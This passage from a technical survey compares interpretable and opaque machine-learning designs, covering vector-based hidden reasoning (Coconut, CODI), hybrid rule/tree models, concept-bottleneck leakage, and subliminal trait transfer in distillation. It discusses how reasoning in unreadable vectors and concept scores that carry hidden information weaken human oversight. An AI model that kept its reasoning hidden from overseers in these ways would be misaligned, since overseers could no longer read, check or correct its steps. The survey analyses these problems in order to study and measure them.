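where $\phi$ stands for the decoder's parameters. The gradient passes through the decoder into $z_k$ and on into the main model, so each vector has to contain enough information to recover its step. The table gives Wei and colleagues' results with GPT-2, first on school maths problems like those in training and then averaged over three other sets.

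| Method | Similar problems | Other problems | Reasoning tokens or vectors readable at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 19.1% | 20.6% | None produced |
| Written reasoning | 42.7% | 45.2% | Yes |
| Coconut | 36.6% | 42.6% | No |
| Coconut with the decoder in training | 44.8% | 46.9% | No |
| CODI | 42.0% | 48.0% | No |
| CODI with the decoder in training | 42.6% | 48.3% | No |

The decoder helped Coconut considerably but CODI very little, perhaps because CODI already learns from a complete written solution. With larger LLaMA models, the decoder improved CODI by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Hidden reasoning is sometimes still less accurate than written reasoning. When Shen and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, CODI solved 55.6% of the problems and written reasoning solved 61.6%. However, CODI ran about 2.7 times as fast as short written solutions and 5.9 times as fast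 as wordy ones.

Reasoning in vectors makes the model harder to oversee. A person or another program can read written reasoning and stop the model before it acts on a bad step, but CODI gives the overseer only six vectors and an answer. Both papers present their methods as interpretable because a person can still translate the vectors into words, and developers could keep Wei and colleagues' decoder to do this. But the main model's answer doesn't depend on what the decoder writes. The step loss ensures that a vector contains its step, at least on the training problems, but the vector can also contain other things, such as an early guess at the answer. The decoder also learned only from worked solutions, so it might write a sensible step even when the hidden reasoning has gone wrong.

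Written reasoning is also an imperfect record. Barbiero and colleagues tested how far the predictions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 depend on the reasoning it writes. The model consistently scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0, where the prediction depends only on what the explanation captures, to 1, where the two are unrelated. Still, the model takes its written steps as input for what comes next, so an overseer can change a step and let the model continue from there. An overseer could not do this with hidden reasoning even if the decoder were kept, because the decoder turns vectors into text but can't turn a corrected sentence back into a vector.

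## Why only the interpretable output is used, and what that costs

Developers often drop the opaque branch even though it is usually more accurate. They hope to get an explanation that is also the computation behind the answer, a guarantee that some of the input had no effect, one answer instead of two that may conflict, and less software to run and audit. How much of this they get depends on the design.

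### What dropping the opaque branch guarantees

A person can test whether an explanation is the real computation by recomputing the answer from it. They can do this by hand for a small tree or a weighted sum of a few concepts. A2R answers from the selected sentence alone, so running its predictor again on that sentence gives the same answer. A post-hoc explanation that approximates the network with a simple model can fail this test, because the simple model's answer may differ from the network's.

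The test covers only the steps after the concepts or the selection. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) describe a tree that identifies birds from concepts such as bill colour, which a neural network estimates from a photograph. They warn that the path through the tree can be wrong about the bird even when the predicted species is right. A user who sees "black bill" on the path knows what the tree acted on, but has to look at the photograph to check whether the bill is black.

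The guarantee that unused input didn't affect the output is strongest for a tree that works directly from named features. If a tree's path to a loan denial tests only income and debt, the applicant's age had no effect, because changing it would leave the applicant on the same path. A text selector provides a weaker guarantee because it processes the whole text before selecting sentences, so rewording an unselected sentence could change the selection. A concept model provides no guarantee about particular pixels, since any pixel can change a concept score.

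A model with one output can't give a user two conflicting answers. FLINT, a system by Parekh and colleagues, keeps both outputs. It gives the classifier's answer and uses the interpreter to explain it. The classifier is just half a percentage point more accurate than the interpreter on CIFAR-10, but the two give the same answer on only 93.2% of images. In a test set of 10,000 images, the interpreter would explain an answer the classifier didn't give about 680 times.

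Parekh and colleagues suggest treating such conflicts as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable, and their figures support this. Let $a$ be the share of images on which only the classifier is right, and $b$ the share on which only the interpreter is right. The classifier is 0.5 percentage points more accurate, so $a - b = 0.5\%$. Since $a + b$ can't exceed the 6.8% of images on which the two disagree, $a$ is at most 3.65%. The classifier must therefore be wrong on at least 46% of the images where they disagree, compared with 15.5% of all images. A developer who deploys only one branch can't detect these disagreements.

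Dropping the opaque branch saves more computation and auditing when the branches share less. The saving is large for Frosst and Hinton's tree, which shares nothing with its teacher, small for A2R, and zero for a Neural-Backed Decision Tree. In Schwartz and colleagues' bird model, one large network predicts the concepts and another, with 22.2 million parameters, gives the opaque answers. Dropping the opaque answers would remove the second network, but an auditor would still have to check the first.

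### Why 95% agreement is not enough

If a developer kept the opaque branch for its accuracy and used the interpretable branch to explain its decisions, the explanations could fail for many of the people most likely to ask for one, even if the two branches nearly always agreed. As a made-up example, suppose each branch refuses 100 of 1,000 loan applications, and 75 applications are on both lists. The branches disagree about 50 applications, 25 from each list, so they agree on 95%. But refused applicants are the most likely to ask for a reason, and the interpretable branch would have approved 25 of the 100 applications that the opaque branch refused, so it can't explain those refusals.

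The other 75 may get a false reason. Suppose the interpretable branch refuses people with low incomes, the opaque branch refuses people from certain postcodes, and in this town the two groups mostly overlap. An applicant who hears that her income was too low might find a better-paid job and apply again, but the opaque branch would still refuse her because of her postcode.

Even if the branches agreed on every test case, this would only show that income and postcode coincide in the test data, and they might no longer do so once the bank started lending in another town. If the interpretable branch makes the decision, the stated reason is the real one, so a higher income does get the applicant her loan. The income rule may still be bad, but the applicant and the regulator can see and dispute it.

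Wang and Lin (2021) add in *Hybrid Predictive Models* that post-hoc explanations can be ambiguous. Two explanation methods, or one method with different settings, can give different reasons for the same prediction, and a user has no obvious way to choose between them.

FLINT's two networks are more closely related than the branches in the loan example, because the interpreter works from the classifier's hidden layers. Parekh and colleagues still concede that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, since the networks differ after those layers. They point out that a developer who cares most about faithfulness could deploy the interpreter alone. On FashionMNIST, that would lower accuracy by 3.7 points.

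### Which errors the opaque branch can reduce

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all functions that the deployed model could compute with any setting of its parameters, for example all decision trees of depth 4. An opaque branch can help training find a better function in $\mathcal{H}$, but once developers delete the branch, it can't add functions to the set. Learning theory makes this precise by splitting the model's avoidable error into three parts:

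$$R(\hat f)-R^* = \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal H})-R^*}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_{\mathcal H})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

$R(f)$ is the error rate of $f$ on new inputs, and $R^*$ is the lowest error rate any function could reach. $f_{\mathcal H}$ is the best function in $\mathcal{H}$, $f_n$ is the one that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\hat f$ is the one that training finds.

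Suppose the unavoidable error rate is 2%, the best tree of depth 4 has an error rate of 6%, the tree that best fits the training data has 9%, and the tree that training produces has 13%. The approximation error is then 4 percentage points, the estimation error is 3 and the optimisation error is 4.

An opaque branch can reduce the estimation error by supplying more informative targets or labelling extra data. It can also reduce the optimisation error by steering training away from poor solutions. If it eliminated both, the tree's error rate would fall to 6%, the lowest possible for a tree of that depth.

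A student may perform worse than its teacher because its model class is too limited or because it was poorly optimised, and the gap between them doesn't show which. On the Letter dataset, Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree performed far worse than its teacher. Panda and colleagues' hard tree, only one level deeper, closed more than half of that gap without a teacher, so much of the gap was probably due to optimisation error rather than the limits of trees.

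A small $\mathcal{H}$ tends to have a larger approximation error but a smaller estimation error. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) illustrates this with a square of 36 cells, each labelled yes or no. A complex model that labels every cell separately has $2^{36}$ possible versions. If the middle 16 cells really form four blocks with one label each, a hybrid can use a simple model for the blocks and the complex one for the other 20 cells, which reduces the number of possible versions to $2^{24}$.

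If $\mathcal{H}$ is finite and contains a perfect classifier, a standard result says that

$$n \ge \frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

training examples are enough to get an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence, the complex model needs 280 examples and the hybrid 197. The hybrid's advantage depends on the middle being as simple as developers assumed. If one block contained both labels, the hybrid would have an approximation error that more data couldn't fix.

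Concept models have an additional limit. The inequality that bounds how much their concepts $C$ and prediction $\hat Y$ can tell about the answer $Y$ also holds with the backbone's features $Z$ in place of the input:

$$I(Y;\hat Y)\;\le\; I(Y;C)\;\le\; I(Y;Z)$$

An opaque head works directly from $Z$, so only $I(Y;Z)$ limits it. Without that head, the deployed model has the tighter limit $I(Y;C)$.

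Training with an opaque branch can raise both limits. The backbone may learn features that carry more information about the answer, and the concept predictions may improve. But training can't make the concepts carry more information than their form allows. For example, identifying one of four equally likely answers takes 2 bits, and a single yes-or-no concept carries at most 1 bit. A model with only that concept can give at most two different answers, so it is right at most half the time, however developers train it.

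The tree in the bird model is close to a limit of this kind. Telling 200 equally common species apart takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, and a path through a tree of depth 8 has at most eight yes-or-no questions, so it carries at most 8 bits. With at most 256 leaves for 200 species, most species can have only one leaf, so one wrongly predicted concept can easily send a bird to the wrong species. The dataset's 112 concepts could carry far more information, but each path uses at most eight of them.

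### Measuring what the opaque branch contributes

A good score for the deployed model doesn't show that the opaque branch helped. To find out, developers need to compare it with the same interpretable model trained alone, an opaque model trained alone, and a version that keeps both branches at inference.

| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model trained with the branch, minus the same model trained alone | What the branch contributed to training |
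| Opaque model alone, minus the interpretable model trained with the branch | What users give up for interpretability |
| Both branches kept, minus the interpretable model trained with the branch | What the opaque branch would add at inference |
| Both branches kept, minus the opaque model alone | Whether the interpretable branch makes the full system better or worse |

The interpretable model trained alone should get as much computing power as the pair, including the computation used to train the teacher and search for good loss weights. The extra computation could go toward more training, a wider search over settings, or restarts from different random parameters. Restarts are especially relevant to text selectors, which can get stuck on the wrong sentence. If ten restarts find the right sentence as reliably as one run with a soft-attention branch, the branch has reduced the number of runs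 needed but hasn't made a better model possible.

Training FLINT's classifier together with the interpreter lowered the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points, but accuracy varied by about that much between runs, so the drop could be due to chance. Parekh and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an interpreter trained on labels without the classifier, so it doesn't show how much the classifier helped the interpreter.

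Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, made a comparison closer to the one in the table's first row. They trained a list of if-then rules to share the work with an already trained opaque model, and compared it with lists from two older methods that ignore the opaque model during training. Each list's score was the accuracy of the rules and the opaque model together, averaged over every possible division of the work. With a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) as the opaque model, the new rules scored highest on seven of eight datasets, but never beat the better of the two older methods by more than 1.1 points.

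When the rules had to answer for every input, they were only about as accurate as ordinary decision trees. This suggests that the opaque model's predictions mostly helped training divide the inputs well between the rules and the opaque model, and did little to make the rules better classifiers. The new method also searched for rules differently, so the opaque model may not account for the whole gain.

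### Routing some inputs to the opaque model

If the interpretable branch alone is too inaccurate, developers can keep the opaque branch and limit which inputs it handles. In Wang and Lin's rule-based hybrid, an input goes first to rules that predict yes and, if none applies, to rules that predict no. If none of those applies either, the opaque model handles it. Training balances accuracy, the number of conditions in the rules, and coverage, the share of inputs the rules handle (which Wang and Lin call transparency). The method needs only predictions from the opaque model, so that model can be a company's proprietary system. An auditor could then inspect the rules but perhaps not the opaque model.

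Schwartz and colleagues do the same with a tree in which a leaf can either give an answer or defer to the opaque model. They minimise the error rate of the whole system plus a price $\lambda$ for each deferred input. The simplest of their three methods grows an ordinary tree and then goes through its leaves. A leaf defers if

$$\text{opaque model's error rate} + \lambda < \text{error rate of the leaf's most common answer}$$

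Suppose the most common answer in a leaf is wrong for 20% of the leaf's examples and the opaque model is wrong for 5%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss from deferring is 5% + 10% = 15%, which is less than 20%, so the leaf defers. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss from deferring is 25%, so the leaf uses its most common answer.

The table gives results for this method on a spam-filtering dataset.

| Share of emails that the tree classifies | Accuracy of the whole system |
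|---|---|
| 0% (opaque model alone) | 94.7% |
| 30.5% | 93.6% |
| 53.7% | 90.9% |
| 79.8% | 83.0% |

The tree can explain about a third of the answers with little loss in performance, but each further increase in that share lowers performance more. The losses might be smaller with more detailed inputs, because the trees' inputs in this test showed only whether each measurement was above or below its median.

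Another of their methods considers the opaque model's accuracy while growing the tree. Its accuracy averaged 85.4% over 15 datasets and all levels of coverage, compared with 84.8% for ordinary trees converted afterwards. When the tree had to answer at least three quarters of the inputs, the ordinary trees did slightly better. On these datasets, the opaque model was useful at inference but contributed almost nothing to the tree's training, whereas developers who plan to drop it hope for the reverse.

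Schwartz and colleagues also prove a limit on what the better-informed method could gain when the opaque model is equally accurate everywhere. Let $R$ be the error rate of the best tree that never defers, and let $z$ be the opaque model's error rate plus $\lambda$. Converting that tree costs at most $\min(R, z)$, because the developer could defer nothing or everything. For comparison, take any leaf of any other tree. Its most common answer has an error rate $q$ of at most one half, so if $z$ is also at most one half, the cheaper of $q$ and $z$ is at least $2zq$. Averaging over the leaves, no tree can cost less than $2zR$. The most that a better tree could save is therefore

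$$\min(R,z)-2zR \;\le\; R(1-2R)\;\le\;\tfrac18$$

For a tree with an error rate of 10%, the limit is 8 points. This is far more than the differences in the experiments, so the theorem only partly explains them. The theorem also doesn't cover an opaque model that is accurate on some inputs and inaccurate on others. Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial dataset to create that situation, with a feature that marked where the opaque model was reliable but carried no information about the answer. Splitting on that feature wouldn't help an ordinary tree, and the better-informed methods clearly did better on this dataset.

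Their bird model uses CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 species. Its tree has a depth of 8 and either classifies an image from yes-or-no concepts or defers to a network that identifies the species directly from the pixels. When the tree classifies 57% of the images, the system is as accurate as a concept bottleneck model that predicts species from concepts with a neural network of about 60,000 parameters. For those images, the path through the tree is a sufficient explanation, meaning that any other image whose predicted concepts follow the same path gets the same answer. In one pair of photographs, the tree identifies a green kingfisher but defers on a belted kingfisher, and the two paths are the same until the test for a grey back.

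The tree handles 57% of images, and the opaque network handles the other 43%. The accuracy is for the whole system, so it doesn't show that a tree of depth 8 could replace the neural network by itself. Concept models also tend to be less accurate than unconstrained ones, so the tree would probably cover fewer images if the system had to match the opaque network instead.

In these designs, a person can follow the decision to defer as easily as the answers. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, however, uses neural networks to decide which inputs go to each interpretable expert, so part of the routing is opaque. On the same bird dataset, its experts were 86% accurate on the 90% of images they covered, and the original opaque network was 88% accurate on all of them. With a final opaque network handling the remaining images, the whole system was 84% accurate,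 which implies this network was right on only about 66% of them.

Comparing 86% with 88% understates the loss in accuracy, because the experts handled the easier images. If the original network was also right on 66% of the hard ones, it must have been right on about 90% of the rest, so the experts were about 4 points less accurate on the images they covered. The complete system also did worse than the opaque network alone, so keeping both branches doesn't necessarily preserve accuracy.

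### Letting the user choose

Pan and colleagues let the user choose between a rule and the opaque model for each input. Their rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies gives the alternative to the opaque model's answer. In one example, the task is to predict whether a child will engage in delinquency, using a survey about the child's life.

| Position in the list | Share of children | Rule's accuracy | Opaque model's accuracy |
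|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

A user who follows the rule at the top of the list and otherwise uses the opaque model loses no accuracy. Following all four rules lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points overall, but by 19 points for the children at the bottom of the list.

The top rule predicts no delinquency. As printed, it applies only to children who have been attacked with a weapon and whose friends have never broken in somewhere to steal. This seems unlikely to describe 84% of the children, so the condition about attacks is probably reversed. An advantage of a readable rule is that people can notice possible errors like this one.

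Pan and colleagues also surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, about how much accuracy they would give up for a rule. About 80% would accept a relative loss of up to 4%, which is 3.4 percentage points for a model with 85% accuracy. At a loss of 5%, about another 20% of them would no longer accept the trade, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. The decisions didn't affect the participants, so people with something at stake might answer differently.

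Pan and colleagues conclude that the user should make the choice, because preferences vary. But this brings back the problem of conflicting answers. If the rule rejects a loan application and the opaque model approves it, a loan officer can pick whichever answer suits her and present it as the system's. The choice is easier to defend if she must make it before seeing either answer.

### Using the opaque model to explain or fit each answer

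In FLINT, the classifier makes every prediction, and the interpreter only explains it using a few attributes, chosen from 36 on CIFAR-10. The attributes have no names, so the system illustrates them with images that activate them strongly. One attribute responds mainly to the wheels of cars and trucks. In a survey using a set of sketches, 20 people judged whether descriptions of the attributes matched the images. They agreed in 77.5% of the cases where the description was meant to match and rejected it in 83.7% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. This is good evidence that people can recognise the attributes, but the survey doesn't test whether the classifier uses them.

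Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, give the final answer to the interpretable model but still need the opaque one for every prediction. Their student is a weighted sum of features, which can't follow a curved relationship across a whole dataset. They therefore fit a new student for each input $x^*$:

$$\hat\beta^*=\arg\min_\beta\;\tfrac12\sum_j S_j\,(y_j-x_j^\top\beta)^2+\frac{\mu}{2\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\big(\phi(x^*)-x^{*\top}\beta\big)^2+\text{penalty}$$

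Here $\phi$ is the teacher, for instance TabPFN, a large pretrained network for tabular data. The weight $S_j$ is larger for training examples whose predicted outcome is close to that of $x^*$, so a patient's model relies mostly on patients with similar predicted risk. The middle term pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's, with a strength that depends on $\mu$, the student's cross-validation error divided by the teacher's, and on $n_{\text{eff}}$, the number of examples that effectively contribute to the fit. The penalty sets many coefficients in $\beta$ to zero. If the teacher is no better than a single linear model, the method uses the linear model for all predictions.

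In a test on predicting the fuel economy of cars, $\mu$ was 2.03 and the median $n_{\text{eff}}$ was 141 examples, so the teacher's prediction counted for as much as $\mu\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}} \approx 24$ of them. The mean squared error was 10.81 for a single linear model, 5.59 for local distillation and 5.25 for the teacher. Over 17 datasets, local distillation always beat the single linear model and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage over it.

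Local distillation avoids the limit on $\mathcal{H}$ by keeping the teacher. Each answer comes from a linear model, but together the models can approximate a curve. Choosing the right model for each answer requires a new prediction from the teacher.

This also limits what the coefficients explain. For one car with average fuel economy, the coefficient for weight was −5.11 miles per gallon per standard deviation. The system might not predict a 5.11 miles per gallon improvement for a car one standard deviation lighter, because that car would get its own teacher prediction, set of similar cars and coefficients. The user can check the final sum but can't fully follow where the coefficients came from.

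The list of features can also be unstable. Craig and colleagues refit each model 100 times with a little random noise and count how often each feature stays in the model. For the same car, weight stayed in every time, but horsepower stayed in only 70% of the refits. In a study of breast cancer samples with 17,322 genes, the median model used 94 genes, and typically only 15 of them stayed in more than 90% of the refits. A doctor who saw one such model without the refits could easily attach importance to a gene that was there by chance.

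### When each choice is reasonable

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. As Ferry and colleagues recount, she also called the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth. If she is right, developers who keep an opaque output usually give up interpretability without gaining accuracy.

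Ferry and colleagues reply that hybrid models let developers measure the trade-off by plotting accuracy against coverage. But such a curve applies only to the methods that produced it. If accuracy falls as coverage rises, better training of the interpretable part might remove some of the loss, as it did for trees on the Letter dataset. Exact search can rule this out on small problems. Ferry and colleagues' method can prove that its rules are the best of their form on the training data, so any remaining gap isn't due to a poor search. Such proofs are often infeasible on larger problems. Schwartz and colleagues' exact search ran out of memory on the two largest of 20 datasets, the larger of which had only about 10,000 examples.

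Wang and Lin reply that the answer depends on how simple a model has to be. Some users accept only a few rules, and with so few, interpretable models more often perform worse than opaque ones on complicated tasks. Rudin's position is stronger if an interpretable model can be as large as an expert is willing to read.

Rudin's view is best supported for tables with a modest number of meaningful features. Even there, the choice of interpretable model matters, since a single linear model did worse than local distillation on all 17 of Craig and colleagues' datasets. With images and text, current concept lists reduce performance, often by a lot. Post-hoc concept models lost 18 points on CIFAR-100, and Barbiero and colleagues' concept-only language model had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque one.

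Deploying the interpretable branch alone makes most sense when people must be able to contest individual decisions and the loss of accuracy is small. A loss of two percentage points means 200 extra mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. If accuracy is the only concern, the explanations have to help people catch at least 200 mistakes, and developers should test whether they do. In Wan and colleagues' survey, people followed the readable model more often than the opaque one even though both were usually wrong, which suggests that explanations can also make mistakes harder to catch. If people can easily check the answers themselves, an opaque model alone may be the better choice.

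FLINT and local distillation are better suited to exploring a model or dataset than to justifying a decision about one person. A researcher can treat an unexpected attribute or gene as a lead and check it with other methods, but someone who was denied a loan needs the actual reason.

A hybrid is reasonable when most inputs are simple and a mistake on the others would have serious consequences. Wang and Lin note that a human decision-maker could replace the opaque model, so a hospital could let rules handle routine cases and send the rest to a doctor. If an opaque model handles them instead, people with unusual cases get an answer without a reason. Developers should report coverage separately for each group of people the system affects, because an average of 57% could mean 80% for one group and 20% for another.

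## What the deployed model still inherits from the opaque branch

Dropping the opaque branch removes its output from later predictions, but it doesn't undo the branch's effect on the remaining parameters or make those parameters readable. In most of the designs above, a neural network still turns the raw input into the concepts or sentences that the readable part uses.

### The backbone stays opaque

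A concept model for knee x-rays can show that a high score for bone spurs raised the grade, but not why the score was high. The score may reflect the bone or the kind of x-ray machine that hospitals with severe cases tend to use. Debot, Barbiero and colleagues point out in *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) that most concept models have this limitation because a black box predicts the concepts.

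High accuracy on concept labels doesn't show that a concept score depends only on its concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes a 2021 study in which Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for concept predictors. They found that even accurate predictors also relied on features that weren't specific to the concept. A more direct test is to edit the input. If covering the joint leaves the "bone spur" score unchanged, or a new background changes it, the score depends on something other than bone spurs. The edits have to look natural, because a network may react oddly to something it never saw in training, such as a grey rectangle.

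Debot and colleagues tried to make concept prediction itself readable. In their model, H-CMR, a neural network predicts only some source concepts directly from the input, and logic rules derive the others. For example, a rule might infer "danger in front" from "pedestrian present". H-CMR learns the rules from data, along with an ordering of the concepts that prevents two concepts from defining each other. Each derived concept has several rules, and another neural network chooses among them for each input:

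$$p(c_i=1)=\sum_k s_k\,l_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the probability of choosing rule $k$, and $l_k$ is 1 if that rule's conditions hold and 0 if they don't. A person can read all the rules in advance, and software can check them against known constraints. Correcting one concept also updates the concepts that depend on it.

The choice of rule is still opaque, because it depends partly on an embedding, a list of unnamed numbers computed from the input. Suppose "danger in front" has two rules, and only the first one's conditions hold. The formula then reduces to $p=s_1$, so the network's choice of rule determines the answer. Debot and colleagues prove that H-CMR can represent any yes-or-no classifier if each concept has at least two rules, whatever the concepts are. This is good for accuracy, but it also means the rules alone may constrain the answer very little. Developers could check this by keeping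 the source concepts fixed, swapping in embeddings from other inputs and counting how many derived concepts change.

The only complete defence is to have no backbone, which isn't practical for photographs or text.

### Concept scores that contain the answer

Leakage is information about the answer that a concept score contains beyond what the concept's name describes. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate it with two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is yes if at least one is true. The made-up scores below show how leakage can happen.

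| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Answer | Score for $c_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.9 |

Rounding the score always gives the right value of $c_1$, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the score also encodes the answer, which is yes whenever the score is above 0.25. If the final layer has learned that threshold, a person who changes a score of 0.4 to 0, the true value of $c_1$, makes a correct answer wrong.

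Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score (CTL):

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

The CTL is the information that the predicted concept $\hat c_i$ gives about the answer $y$, minus the information that the true concept $c_i$ gives, divided by the answer's total information $H(y)$. If the four cases in the table are equally common, $H(y)$ is 0.81 bits. The true $c_1$ gives 0.31 bits and the predicted $\hat c_1$ gives all 0.81, so the CTL is $(0.81 - 0.31)/0.81 \approx 0.62$.

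Their main experiment compares pairs of models that look equally good by the usual measures. They gave each model's final layer the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on them. The concept weight is the weight of the concept loss relative to the answer loss.

| Dataset | Form of the scores | Concept weight | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Points lost when given true concepts |
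|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | Logits | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 |
| dSprites | Logits | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | Logits | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 |

Both 3dshapes models predict every concept and every answer correctly, but one loses two thirds of its accuracy when someone replaces its concept scores with the true values. A developer who checked only accuracy without this replacement would have no reason to prefer the other model.

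An opaque branch can make leakage worse. The gradient of an agreement loss changes the concept scores in whatever way brings the final answer closer to the opaque branch's. If the named concepts aren't enough to match the opaque branch's answer, extra information in the scores reduces the loss. A stop-gradient between the concept scores and the final layer prevents this, as long as the agreement loss doesn't reach the concept predictor by another path.

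### Testing for leakage and limiting it

Across eight datasets, CTL correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when given true concepts. The Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure, was well above zero even for models that can't leak, and it varied a lot when Parisini and colleagues recalculated it for the same model. These flaws weaken the evidence for one proposed remedy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that limits how much information flows from the input into the concepts, and reports less leakage on the Oracle Impurity Score and a related measure. The penalty may well work, but it needs testing with a better measure.

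A low CTL can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a version that represents concepts as probability distributions, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scores so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but the point about ECBM doesn't depend on them. A low leakage score is meaningful only if the answer uses the concepts, so developers have to check that first.

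*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that doesn't require estimating mutual information. It starts with the concepts least correlated with the answer and trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on their predicted scores. If the predicted scores work better, they contain information about the answer that the true values don't. The result may depend on the choice of classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that this choice affected the stability of their own leakage measure, which they tested mostly on synthetic data.

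The surest defence against leakage is to train the concept predictor and the final layer separately, both on true concept labels, and to round each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the final layer. The final layer then never trains on predicted scores, so it can't learn to use extra information encoded in them. H-CMR also rounds its concepts, partly for this reason. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, note that separate training teaches the final layer on perfect concepts, while in use it receives imperfect predictions. They prefer to train the concept predictor first, freeze it, and train the final layer on its scores. This removes the mismatch and keeps the answer's gradient from reaching the concept predictor, although unrounded scores can still leak information.

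The final layer stores an ideal list of present and absent concepts for each class and picks the class whose list is closest to the concept scores. This is easier to check than a weighted sum because a user can see which concept made the match doubtful. In an example with eight concepts, the total distance is 1.4, and 0.5 of it comes from one concept that should be absent but has a score of 0.5.

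Raising the concept weight also reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues found that models could fail to learn the task properly when the weight was above about 10.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that removing all leakage can make a model useless when the list of concepts is incomplete. With the reduced set of 22 bird concepts, a model with separately trained parts identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 extra unlabelled values identified 73.3%, with almost the same concept quality. This leaky model had an additional loss like Marcou and colleagues', computed with every concept set to its true value, so it also responded well to corrections. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts.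 Without the additional loss, they shared only 2.0.

This is a good argument for the additional loss, but a weaker one for calling the leaky model interpretable. Looking only at the five largest weights leaves out hundreds of smaller ones, which together could decide an answer. The difference in accuracy also means the two models give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds. Parisini and colleagues add that a model that responds poorly to corrections must be leaky, but one that responds well may be leaky too.

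Another experiment in the same defence supports their caution. It used an ordinary opaque network trained without a concept loss, but with 22 of its neurons set to the true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and those neurons came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 81%. A model can therefore respond sensibly to corrections even if its concept scores are mediocre.

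Developers can switch off leaked information if it is held in separate unlabelled values, but any that is in the concept scores stays in the deployed model after the opaque branch is dropped.

### Errors and hidden traits from a teacher

A student that imitates its teacher too closely copies the teacher's mistakes, as in the worked example with a blended target. To detect this, developers can count how often the student and teacher give the same wrong answer on held-out data, and compare that count with the one for a student trained on labels alone.

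Some traits can pass to a student through outputs that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as subliminal learning. In their simplest experiment, a small network has one output for each of the ten handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label during training, but it can then classify digits far better than chance.

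Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, with a range from 26% to 76%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial parameters as the teacher | 75.2% |
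| Different initial parameters | 9.5% |
| Same initial parameters, only the backbone trains | 73.1% |
| Same initial parameters, only the extra outputs' layer trains | 8.4% |
| No distillation | 8.4% |

The transfer goes through the backbone and requires a shared starting point. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let $d$ be the change in the teacher's parameters while it learned digits, and let $J$ describe how the extra outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. At the start, the student's extra outputs differ from the teacher's by about $Jd$. A gradient step on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, changes the student's parameters by $\eta J^\top J d$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

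$$d\cdot(\eta J^\top J d)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\;\ge\;0$$

so the student moves partly in the direction in which the teacher moved, unless the extra outputs are completely unaffected by what the teacher learned. If the student starts somewhere else, the difference between the two networks no longer consists only of what the teacher learned, and the argument fails.

This covers only the first step. Kitkana and Arora found that the two gradients stayed aligned on about 78% of later steps, but only very weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.008. When they removed the aligned part of each step, the student's accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. The weak alignment therefore caused the transfer.

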